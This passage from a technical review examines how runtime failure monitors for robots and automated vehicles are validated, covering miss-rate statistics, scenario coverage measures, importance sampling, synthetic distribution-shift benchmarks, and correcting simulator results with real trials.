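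The study does provide direct evidence that injected faults can make a monitor look better than it is. Of the 320 failures, 90 arose naturally from the policy's mistakes, and the researchers induced the other 230, for example by forcing the gripper open or covering the image with artificial blood. The wrist-camera monitors missed 1% of the induced failures but 12% of the natural ones. A test with only induced failures would have understated the miss rate on the policy's own errors by a factor of about nine.

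The wrist-camera monitors raised two false alarms in 40 successful simulated runs and none in 40 real ones. Huang and colleagues set each threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs, which by the conformal rule gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. That limit applies to the average rate over all the sets of 19 runs they might have collected. For a particular set of independent runs, the probability that the true rate exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁹, so there is a 38% chance that it exceeds 5% and a 14% chance that it exceeds 10%. Farid and colleagues raised this objection to conformal methods in 2022. Their own bound holds for a given training set with probability 1 − δ, but requires far more data.

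### What refitting costs and what it hides

The monitors differ greatly in how much real data they needed.

| Monitor | Real data for the network | Real data for the threshold | Real failures used to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | None | None | None |
| RAPT on the humanoid | None | Three minutes of normal movement | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 100 demonstrations per task | 19 successful runs per task | None |
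| VLA-FAIL | The policy's training demonstrations | 20 successful runs per task | None |
| SAFE | Successes and failures on ten tasks | Successful runs on the same tasks | Up to 300 |
| MIND | Recorded attempts at each task | The same attempts | Up to 11 or 14 per task |

An engineer who can collect such data may have no reason to use a simulated monitor unchanged, since recording three minutes of normal movement takes little effort and gives a threshold that suits the real robot. But the miss rate measured in simulation does not apply to the refitted monitor. Measuring a new one requires real failures, not just normal recordings, and even the 80 failures in the surgical tests are far fewer than the 299 needed to establish a miss rate below 1%.

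Running the monitor built in simulation on the real recordings before refitting it would show how much performance was lost in transfer, and would take some computing time. For monitors that read a policy's internal activity, such as SAFE and MIND, this test requires the same policy to control both robots. *SAFE* points out that separately trained copies of a policy have different internal features, so a monitor fitted to the simulated robot's policy may produce meaningless scores on the real robot's policy, even if the two robots behave alike. A consistency check on the planned movements avoids this difficulty because it has no trained network and only its threshold has to transfer.

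## What scenario coverage can and cannot show

Physical tests of monitors are small, so engineers rely on simulated ones. They often defend the results by showing how much of the operating domain the scenarios covered, and some safety standards ask for this evidence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A list of parameters, such as road type, weather and the speeds of other vehicles, describes the operating domain.
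2. The tests cover the relevant combinations of those parameters.
3. The monitor performs well on the tests.
4. Therefore, it will perform well in use.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires the tests to contain the failures that occur in use, in roughly the same proportions.

### Turning the operating domain into parameters

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) treats the operating domain as a space with one dimension per parameter. The volume of this space is the range of each continuous parameter multiplied together with the number of options for each discrete one. The coverage ratio is the volume in which testers have verified safety, divided by the total volume.

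Suppose another car cuts in at a gap of 5 to 45 metres, with a speed difference of 0 to 20 metres per second, in one of four kinds of weather. The volume of this scenario space is 40 × 20 × 4 = 3,200. If a tester has verified the monitor for gaps above 15 metres, at every speed difference and in three kinds of weather, the verified volume is 30 × 20 × 3 = 1,800, so coverage is 56%. The untested 44% includes all the shortest gaps, where a collision is most likely.

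Each simulated run tests only one point in the scenario space. To count a region of that space as verified, the tester must assume that the monitor behaves similarly between the tested points. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reject this kind of assumption for software, because software can fail under specific, non-obvious combinations of events.

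### Counting the combinations tried

Most coverage measures divide each parameter into bins and count the bins that the tests reach. *WM-Cov* (2026) does this for single parameters and for pairs, then takes a weighted average of the two results.

If a scenario has ten parameters with five values each, five runs can try every value, and a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover all 1,125 pairs of values. Testing every full combination would take 9,765,625 runs. Any three parameters have 125 combinations of values, so 40 runs can cover at most 32% of them. A monitor that misses failures only when a low sun, a wet road and a white lorry coincide could therefore pass a test with 100% pairwise coverage.

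Measured coverage also depends on the choice of categories. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) measured coverage in highD, a collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a car cutting in, and labelled them with 18 tags, such as "truck". Every pairing of category and tag had at least ten examples, so coverage was 100% by that standard.

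However, only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to any scenario. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100% without any new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues also give an extreme example with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere. These would cover every moment of every drive but could leave out how an important vehicle moved.

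### When driving logs stop producing new types

Testers can also collect driving logs until new types of scenario stop appearing. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned this into a statistical stopping rule. Suppose an undiscovered type makes up a share p of all scenarios. By the same algebra that gave 299 failures for a miss rate of 1%, a 95% chance of finding it takes S independent samples, where

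S = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If p is 0.1%, S is 2,995.

The full method simulates drawing scenarios until every known type and one hypothetical new type have appeared. Hauer and colleagues needed 2,991 samples with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45. The totals were close because the hypothetical type was the rarest and took longest to find. In one invented highway dataset of 50,000 scenarios, 46,561 were needed for a 99% chance of finding a type that makes up 0.01% of scenarios, so collection could stop. But the rule considers only one missing type at a time. If 500 undiscovered types each made up 0.005% of scenarios, each would fall below that 0.01% share, but together they would account for 2.5%.

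Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the rule to real recordings from highD. A neural network sorted three-second scenarios into categories, and the researchers calculated how many scenarios they needed for a 95% chance of seeing every category, including a new one with a share of 0.1%:

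| Categories | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The network's training data contained 9,841 scenarios, so the same recordings are complete when sorted into 64 categories but far from complete when sorted into 128. The jump is about what one would expect if using 128 categories left one of them with a single scenario, since finding a type that makes up 1 in 9,841 scenarios takes about 29,500 samples. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. They had also balanced the data to make lane changes to each side as common as staying in lane, so the category frequencies are not those of real traffic.

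### Weighting situations by how often they occur

Another measure weights each scenario type by its share of ordinary driving. In this invented example, a car fails once per 10,000 runs:

| Scenario type | Runs per million | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 900,000 | 10 |
| Changing lanes | 90,000 | 10 |
| Another car cutting in | 9,000 | 30 |
| Debris on the road | 1,000 | 50 |

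Tests of following and lane changing cover half of the scenario types. These types account for 99% of the runs but only 20% of the failures. The tests could give a good estimate of the monitor's false alarm rate, because almost all failure-free runs are of these types, but they provide little evidence about its miss rate.

Simulated traffic may also contain some situations more or less often than real traffic does. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) compared 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator with 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse, a dataset recorded in six American cities. They represented each scene as a graph of vehicles and their relations, such as one following another, and searched the graphs for 18 patterns. A car moving out of the lane ahead at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of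 the simulated ones. Simple following appeared in 31.8% of the real scenes and 42.3% of the simulated ones.

If a pattern only had to occur to count as covered, about six simulated scenes would be enough to cover the intersection pattern. Even well-represented patterns had gaps. In scenes with one vehicle ahead and another in a neighbouring lane, the simulator produced too few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. These gaps reflect the script Mühlenstädt and Bause wrote to generate traffic, which varied vehicles and behaviour at random, and not the limits of CARLA. Still, they show how much simulated traffic can differ from real traffic, even when it is varied, if nobody has matched the two.

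### Importance sampling

At one failure per 10,000 ordinary runs, 299 failures take about 3 million runs. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each run gets the weight wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ). Let Fᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, and let Mᵢ be 1 if the monitor gives no timely alarm. Over N runs,

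- failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢFᵢ
- miss rate ≈ Σ wᵢFᵢMᵢ / Σ wᵢFᵢ.

Suppose a tester divides 10,000 runs equally among the four types in the table. This produces about 134 failures on average, compared with one in 10,000 runs of ordinary driving. Each of the roughly 125 debris failures has a weight of 0.1%/25% = 0.004. With these weights, the estimated failure rate is correct on average.

The estimate from a single experiment can still be far off. A failure while following a car has a weight of 3.6, as much as 900 debris failures combined. About 3% of such experiments would include one, and their estimated failure rate would typically be more than four times too high. If the monitor missed that failure, the estimated miss rate would be at least 80%. The tester therefore has to keep running many common scenarios as well as the dangerous ones.

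To set the weights, the tester must also know how often each scenario occurs in use. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that methods of this kind typically depend on detailed data or a validated simulation model. If p is wrong, the formula gives a wrong answer however many runs the tester adds. A scenario that the test can never draw contributes nothing to the estimate, even if it causes half of the real failures.

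### Why a search does not give a rate

A search such as EvoEye's can find failures quickly, but it usually doesn't draw scenarios with known probabilities, so the tester has no q for the formula. If a search finds 200 failures in 1,000 runs, the 20% measures how often the search succeeded. All 200 may be variations on one cut-in that happens once in a decade, or they may come from a situation that happens every day.

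Hauer and colleagues recommend dividing the operating domain into scenario types and searching within each for extreme cases, so that the search doesn't use all its runs on one type. To estimate a rate, the tester can then draw new scenarios at random around the failures found, with known probabilities, and reweight them.

A collection of failures also goes out of date. In an example from Hauer and colleagues, a car changes lanes into a gap and comes too close to the vehicle in front. The next software version keeps a larger distance and stays in its lane, so the same test no longer contains a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that reusing recorded drives is therefore generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new tests. A monitor's tests can become useless in the same way. If an update to the driving software removes the old failures, the monitor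 has nothing to detect in those tests, while the new version may fail in scenarios nobody has searched.

### Covering failures as well as situations

Coverage measures usually count situations, but a monitor's miss rate depends on failures, and several kinds of failure can occur in the same situation. When a car cuts in during rain, the perception network may stop detecting it, or the brakes may respond late. A monitor that checks whether the camera and radar agree may catch the detection failure but not the late braking. A hundred simulated cut-ins in rain that all involve the detection failure would cover the situation without testing the monitor on late braking.

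Running more simulations does not correct an unrealistic mix of failures. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of type A failures and 40% of type B failures. If the simulator produces 90% type A and 10% type B, the measured miss rate approaches 4.9% as the number of runs grows. If the real mix is 60% type A and 40% type B, the actual miss rate is 16.6%.

- Simulated miss rate: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%
- Real miss rate: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 40% = 16.6%

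With 299 simulated failures, the 95% margin of error around the estimated miss rate of 4.9% is about 2.4 percentage points. With 29,900 failures, which would take about 299 million ordinary runs, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points, but the estimate is still less than a third of the real miss rate.

Reporting the miss rate separately for each type lets the tester recalculate the total for a different mix. But only about 30 of the 299 failures are type B, so the 40% miss rate for that type has a margin of error of about 18 points. This makes the recalculated total of 16.6% uncertain by about 7 points. Testing more type B failures would reduce this error, but the real proportions must still come from failures in actual use.

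Salako and Muhammad studied a related loss of detail in logs from a monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned manoeuvres. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, an engineer can't tell misses from false alarms. They show that even deliberately cautious assumptions about the missing detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Labelling the cases is also difficult, because when a car brakes and stays safe, someone must reconstruct what would have happened without braking to tell whether it was necessary.

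### Situations nobody modelled

A coverage measure can include only the situations on its list. Hauer and colleagues use kangaroos as an example of how one new object can challenge a driving system. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) added 17 new classes of scenario to CARLA, including animals crossing the road and walls blocking it. The two routes in each of its 100 pairs have the same location and traffic, and differ only in the feature under test.

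*Fail2Drive* tested seven driving models on unfamiliar routes, where their success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to familiar routes. The four strongest models went from nearly perfect scores to zero when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the road. One of them had a laser scanner that could detect the wall. A test could cover every standard CARLA scenario without including any of these situations. *Fail2Drive* did not test monitors, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer to real roads.

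Statistics can estimate how much remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) sets out, is

probability that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of cases.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 scenarios, and 12 types appear only once. A scenario picked at random from the log then has a 12 in 10,000 chance of being the only one of its type. The chance that the next scenario is of a new type should therefore be about 0.12%.

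The method also applies to failures. If six of 299 simulated failures have causes that appear only once, about 2% of the simulator's failures have causes the tester has not yet seen. If the monitor missed all of these failures, its miss rate could be about two percentage points higher than measured. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions with too few examples, since a single example is rarely enough to judge performance.

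These estimates apply only to the source of the data. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios common in the mountains. Likewise, more CARLA runs cannot reveal a fault that CARLA does not simulate. Someone must also recognize when a scenario is of a new type. The network that Roßberg and colleagues used assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it would not flag a kangaroo on the motorway as new.

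### Limits on claims of very high reliability

Even tests that reproduce ordinary use perfectly can establish only modest reliability. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342,000 years.

Fixing faults during testing gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 3.6 times as long after 130 failures as after 40, but reaching the 130th failure took almost 12 times as much testing as reaching the 40th. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

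A monitor seems to get around this limit. If a car fails once per 10,000 runs and the monitor misses 1% of failures, only one run in a million ends in a failure without a timely alarm. Neither rate is extremely low, and 299 failures without a miss are enough to support the 1% miss rate.

Observing 299 failures in ordinary use takes about 3 million runs, and that many runs without an undetected failure would directly demonstrate an undetected-failure rate of one in a million. Testing the failure rate and the monitor's detection rate separately therefore saves runs only if the tester provokes failures, and the mix of provoked failures may differ from the mix in ordinary use.

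Other evidence, such as a review of the design, can reduce the testing required. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses Bayesian statistics to combine such evidence with road tests, updating a prior degree of belief as results arrive. According to the paper, justifying a strong enough prior belief for driverless cars is an unsolved problem.

### Replies from defenders of scenario-based testing

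Defenders of scenario-based testing reply that road testing is worse, because most of its miles are uneventful, while a designed scenario can test a dangerous situation directly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) says researchers widely accept scenario-based testing as more effective and efficient than field testing, but it also says full coverage may be impossible, even with unlimited data.

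Others try to connect scenario-based testing with mileage-based testing. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* proposes calculating how many scenarios correspond to the distance a road test would require. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, model the probability of failure per scenario and conclude that neither scenarios nor miles are always the better basis for testing. Efficiency is a good reason to use scenarios, but it does not answer the objection about the failure mix.

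Companies do not rely on scenario coverage alone. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies that develop or test automated driving. The experts described combining simulation with tests on tracks and public roads, and one described releasing software in stages with mileage targets. Some companies add situations from road data to their scenario collections, so a situation nobody modelled can become a test after a car first meets it. None of the experts reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. Nine interviews cannot represent the industry, but *From Research to Practice* (2026) also found that practitioners valued coverage-driven testing and struggled to set a target for it.

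Coverage is most reliable as a way to find gaps. De Gelder and colleagues use low coverage figures to decide which data or scenario categories to add, and this does not require knowing the real mix of failures. For a monitor, the table should list causes of failure as well as situations. If the cell for late braking in rain is empty, the tester knows the monitor's miss rate there is unmeasured, however high the total coverage is.

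## Benchmarks that create distribution shift artificially

When a coverage table shows that a monitor hasn't been tested in fog, a tester can wait for real fog or add simulated fog to existing images. Adding it creates a synthetic shift, a deliberate difference between the data a system was built on and the data it now receives. The tester alters images the system handles well and checks whether the monitor's score rises. Most alterations change more than the tester intended, so a monitor can do well on the test by reacting to a side effect instead of the intended change.

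| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What a monitor could detect instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Pixel values | Scene, objects and correct labels | The filter's own pattern, such as fog equally thick near and far |
| Pasted objects | One patch of the image | The rest of the photograph | Hard edges, or lighting that doesn't match |
| Rendered worlds | Objects, road layout or behaviour | Everything else in the simulator | The look of computer graphics |
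| A second dataset | Place, camera and season, all at once | At most the list of categories | Resolution or image compression |
| Generated edits | Whatever the written instruction asks for | Ideally, the rest of the scene | Wrong shadows, or camera views that disagree |

### Filters and real weather

The best-known filter benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It takes photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 categories of object, and adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions, each at five strengths. The correct labels stay the same, so nobody has to label the new images.

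Taori and colleagues (2020) found that networks that handled synthetic shifts well were hardly any better on natural ones. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, accept this for shifts made with filters but argue that newer generative models can produce more realistic tests.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) concludes that filters are a reliable substitute for real conditions overall. The study tested networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a category such as road or person. It compared their accuracy under 15 filters with their accuracy on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across the networks, average accuracy under the filters had a correlation of 0.76 with accuracy in the real conditions. Individual filters varied widely, with correlations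 of 0.87 for snow, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between the brightness filter and real night.

A correlation of 0.76 is less impressive than it sounds, because a good network tends to do well on any images, including unaltered ones. A synthetic test is worth running only if it predicts real performance better than the data the tester already has. Loiseau and colleagues checked this for fog with 40 networks. Accuracy in real fog had a correlation of 0.78 with accuracy on unaltered images, but only 0.70 with accuracy under the ImageNet-C fog filter. The correlation was 0.82 for a physics-based fog simulator and 0.89 for images from a large generative model. For night, accuracy on generated images had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy on real ones, more than double the figure for unaltered images.

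### Predicting accuracy from a network's own signals

Those correlations concern a network's accuracy, not a monitor's errors. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is closer to monitoring. It tests ten methods that estimate a network's accuracy on new images without the correct answers, often from the same signals that monitors use. One method sets a confidence threshold using familiar images, then predicts accuracy as the share of new images whose confidence is above that threshold.

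The benchmark has 29 test sets and 1,444 trained networks. For each test set, Yu and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the networks with the true ranking, and counted a method as effective if the rank correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Test set | What changed | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Filters on very small images | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Filters at the highest strength | 4 |
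| TinyImageNet-C | Filters at the highest strength | 2 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 9 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual camera angles | 5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new collection of similar photographs | 5 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0 |
| CelebA | Blond men, rare in the training data | 0 |

Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but cannot cope with complex natural shifts. Across the same 109 networks, the synthetic corruptions in ImageNet-C were no easier for these methods than the natural shifts in ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2. New backgrounds, a natural shift, were as easy as synthetic corruptions of tiny images.

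How the network fails seems to matter more. In CelebA, most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, so networks learn to associate the two and classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. One method ranked the networks in nearly reverse order on these images (correlation −0.92). A monitor that relies on low confidence would also miss such errors. Noise and blur usually lower a network's confidence along with its accuracy, so a test that used only such filters would not reveal the problem.

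### Pasted objects and real ones

Road-anomaly benchmarks let researchers compare detectors directly on synthetic and real examples. The detector must give a high score to every pixel of an object that the driving network never learned, such as a sofa on the road. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) includes one test set made by pasting animals, furniture and other objects into ordinary street photographs. It also includes Lost & Found, a set of photographs of real obstacles, partly to expose methods that detect the pasting instead of the object.

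A third set used objects from the web, and the researchers released new versions over time. Between March and June 2019, they improved the pasting by adding motion blur, distance-based blur and the glow of overexposed areas. The table shows average precision in per cent for five of the 11 methods.

| Detector | Real objects | Pasted objects | Web objects, March | Web objects, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
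| Density of internal activity (best version on pasted objects) | 4.3 | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 |
| Repeated runs with random parts switched off | 9.8 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Extra category for unknown pixels | 10.3 | 45.0 | 52.9 | 56.8 |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 |
| Classifier's confidence | 1.8 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

The real obstacles are much smaller than the pasted objects, and even random scores do worse on them, so the methods' rankings can be compared between the two sets but their absolute scores cannot. The rankings changed a great deal. The density method, a novelty detector, ranked first of 11 on pasted objects but fifth on real ones. The Dirichlet network, which is trained to express a separate kind of uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs, ranked seventh on pasted objects and first on real ones.

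The density method's score nearly halved with the improved pasting, while three of the other four methods in the table improved and the fourth barely changed, so the June images were not simply harder. The density method had probably relied in part on flaws in the March pasting, although the objects changed as well. Over all 11 methods, the rank correlation between the web set and the real objects works out at 0.51 for March and 0.69 for June. With so few methods the rise could be chance, but it is what one would expect if better pasting makes a better test.

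The edge left by pasting can be a strong signal for detectors of faked faces. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) tested detectors on real faces altered only by a 10% change in brightness, with a sharp edge around the changed area. The detectors separated these images from untouched ones with an AUROC above 0.96. With the edge blurred, a leading detector needed a brightness change of about 60% to do as well. Road-anomaly detectors are different networks, but they could learn the same shortcut.

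The best recent detectors do well on both pasted and real objects. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 95.3% on the pasted objects and 93.1% on Lost & Found. These results are strong evidence that the detector doesn't merely find edges, but weaker evidence about how it would perform on roads in general, because real benchmarks have peculiarities too. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) points out that the Lost & Found objects are small and mostly near the centre of the image, covering 0.23% of all pixels. The real anomalies in its own dataset cover 13.8% of pixels and can appear anywhere in the image.

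Rendering the object and the street together avoids the edge that pasting leaves. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) describes StreetHazards, which has 250 models of unusual objects in streets built with CARLA and a game engine. But the whole image is then artificial. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that, in CARLA images, an object detector inside a monitor often detected objects that weren't there, especially traffic signs and street lights. The monitor could then flag the resulting fragments as anomalies, and a tester would count those as false alarms even though a real camera image might not have caused them.

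### Changing one thing at a time

*Fail2Drive* controls for side effects by pairing routes that have the same graphics and differ in only one feature. If a driving model succeeds on one route and fails on the other, that feature probably caused the failure.

Gerstenecker and colleagues used this to find what the models relied on. CARLA's standard roadworks have a large warning sign and a row of cones. Without the sign, TransFuser++'s combined driving score fell from 33 out of 100 to zero. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero, even though the warning sign still blocked the lane. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects instead of images, so unfamiliar graphics cannot explain its failure. It had learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than obstacles in general. The researchers also wrote a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data. It completed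 95% of the altered routes, so most of them were possible to complete.

The paired design would suit monitors well because it would measure false alarms under a harmless shift separately from misses under a dangerous one. If a monitor's score is equally high on both routes of a pair, the monitor is not reacting to the change. Some altered routes add things that should make no difference, such as cones in the next lane, and an alarm on these routes is false if the car drives on safely.

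### A second dataset as the unknown

The easiest way to create a shift is to use another dataset, but this gives the least control over what changes. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and used two others as the shifted data, keeping only the categories they shared. Six detectors distinguished one of the new collections from the original with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that such a test combines several sources of variation without isolating any. The network they used still classified 84% of the new images correctly, so most alarms would be needless even if a detector identified the new collection perfectly.

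The second dataset may also overlap with the first. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets that researchers often use as unknowns for ImageNet, and found one image that was also in ImageNet. They also set a similarity threshold that 95% of ImageNet's own images pass, and between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly unknown images passed it too.

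Their main experiment tested seven novelty detectors, using each of 17 datasets in turn as the familiar data. The detectors' ranking reversed repeatedly between datasets. With thresholds that wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images, every detector missed more than 80% of the unknown ones for at least one dataset. De la Jara and colleagues trace this to two signals: how strongly an image matches its best category, and how far that category stands out from the others. On photographs of birds, the first signal separates known from unknown almost perfectly. A detector that uses it missed 2% of the unknown images, while one that uses only the second signal missed 23%. On ImageNet, the second signal works better.

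*SABRE* (2026) reports a more extreme case: several detectors that work on ordinary photographs score below chance on images of human tissue. Most of these comparisons use only real images, so a change in ranking between a synthetic set and a natural one doesn't prove that the synthetic images caused it. A real dataset from the wrong domain can mislead a tester just as badly.

### Edited images checked against real trials

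Generative models can make a specific change to a real photograph from a written instruction. Loiseau and colleagues used one to insert 42 kinds of object, such as armchairs and zebras, into street scenes. They computed standard anomaly scores from the outputs of their 40 networks. The results on 656 images picked by hand for realism had correlations of about 0.8 with the results on real anomalies. The correlations were somewhat weaker when all 23,040 images were used.

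They also inserted generated cars, which the networks know well, as a control. The networks reacted to these much as they do to real cars, so traces of the editing were not enough to produce a high score. However, the experiment compares many networks using the same two scores, so it provides little evidence about whether different kinds of monitor would keep their ranking.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) checked edited images against a physical robot arm that picks up objects. An image model edited the robot's camera images to show twelve changes: three lighting colours, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height. A novelty detector then measured how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image was from its representations of normal images.

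The two policies they tested succeeded in about 65% of ordinary attempts, so the researchers set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images. For each change, the forecast was

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged.

The researchers used 100 edited images per change and compared the forecasts with at least 20 real trials of each policy. The forecasts were wrong by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other, and the rank correlations between predicted and actual success were 0.8 and 0.7. If the true success rate was 50%, even a perfect forecast would differ from the rate measured in 20 trials by about 9 points on average, so the 10-point error is about as low as this test could show. When the researchers gave the detector real images of the changed scenes, its errors were 20 and 21 points. That comparison is noisy because the detector had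 only about 20 real images per change, but there is no sign that editing made the forecasts worse.

A detector that correctly forecasts the failure rate under a condition is not necessarily a good runtime monitor. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts fail under blue light and the detector flags 60 attempts, so its forecast is exactly right. If the flags are unrelated to the failures, the detector misses 40% of the failures on average, and in the worst case 67%. *Predictive Red Teaming* did not measure how well the flags matched individual failures. The method also cannot predict the effect of changes that a camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object, and Majumdar and colleagues note that their lighting edits did not change the shadows.

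*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, extends the approach from single images to whole attempts at a task. A video model generates eight seconds of what the robot's four cameras would show as it moves. The researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real props, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study. For the strongest policy, the video model correctly predicted that distracting objects would harm performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. However, its predicted success rates were consistently too low, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated video. A monitor might well raise an alarm at such an object, and the tester would learn nothing from this about how the monitor behaves on the real robot.

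### What a valid benchmark for monitors requires

A synthetic shift must make the system fail for the same reason as the real one. A brightness filter changes the whole image, while a low sun obscures part of it, so a monitor that catches failures under the filter may miss those in glare. Testers therefore need to check why the system failed as well as how often. In *Fail2Drive*, snow and stickers on stop signs raised one model's rate of stopping offences from 6% to 33%. CARLA penalized the model for stopping too far from the line, but the increase could be mistaken for a failure to recognize the signs. Testers also need a control, like the generated cars, that applies the same editing without the intended change. If a monitor's score rises on the control, the monitor is detecting the editing.

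The benchmark must also rank monitors in the same order as real use does. The comparison should include different kinds of monitor, because Fishyscapes shows that a method can go from seventh to first. It should also include more than a few monitors, because chance alone would put three in the right order one time in six.

Confirming either condition requires a real sample that comes from the monitor's own operating domain and contains failures. No study described here does this for a runtime monitor. Fishyscapes and Loiseau et al. used real objects but scored the detection of unfamiliar pixels instead of failures. Majumdar et al. counted real failures but did not measure whether the detector caught each one. For now, a high score on a synthetic benchmark is a reason to test a monitor further, but a poor estimate of its miss rate.

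### Why testers still use synthetic shifts

Real images of road anomalies are scarce. *ClimaOoD* (2025) notes that one of the more varied datasets has only 468. Loiseau and colleagues could generate an image in about four seconds on an ordinary graphics card, and found that about 500 images, or half an hour of computing, were enough for stable results. They could also show a flooded street or a burning building without having to find a real one.

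Artificial shifts let testers control severity, which natural data rarely allows. A tester can thicken the fog step by step and record when the car starts to fail and when the monitor raises its alarm. If the car first leaves the road at level 4, an alarm at level 3 is useful, one at level 1 would stop the car in light mist, and one at level 5 comes too late. However, the levels are arbitrary, and the choice of level affects the results. Agnihotri and colleagues used level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, whereas Yu and colleagues used only level 5 for ImageNet-C.

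An imperfect ranking of conditions can also reduce the number of real trials needed. Majumdar and colleagues took the three changes under which one policy was forecast to perform worst, recorded about an hour of new demonstrations under each, and retrained the policy. Its success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. Someone testing a monitor could use the same forecasts to choose which conditions to stage on the physical robot first.

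## Correcting simulated results with real data

Physical trials chosen with the help of a simulator can also correct the error rates measured in it. A simulated rate has two sources of error. Sampling error arises because the tester ran only some of the possible scenarios, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. Simulator bias is the difference between the rate the simulator would give after unlimited runs and the real rate, so more runs do not reduce it.

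Sampling error can be large even in a simulator. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points after 10 episodes and 10 points after 100. With enough episodes, sampling error can become so small that a biased estimate looks accurate. In the earlier example, 29,900 simulated failures gave a precise miss rate that was less than a third of the real one.

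### Pairing real runs with simulated twins

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few measured results with many predicted ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. The tester works as follows:

1. Draw scenarios at random, in the proportions in which they occur in use.
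2. Run all of them in the simulator.
3. Choose n of them at random and run those on the real machine too, so that each real run has a simulated twin.
4. Subtract the simulated result from the real one in each pair, and average the differences.
5. Add this average to the average of all the simulated results.

The corrected estimate is therefore

average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs.

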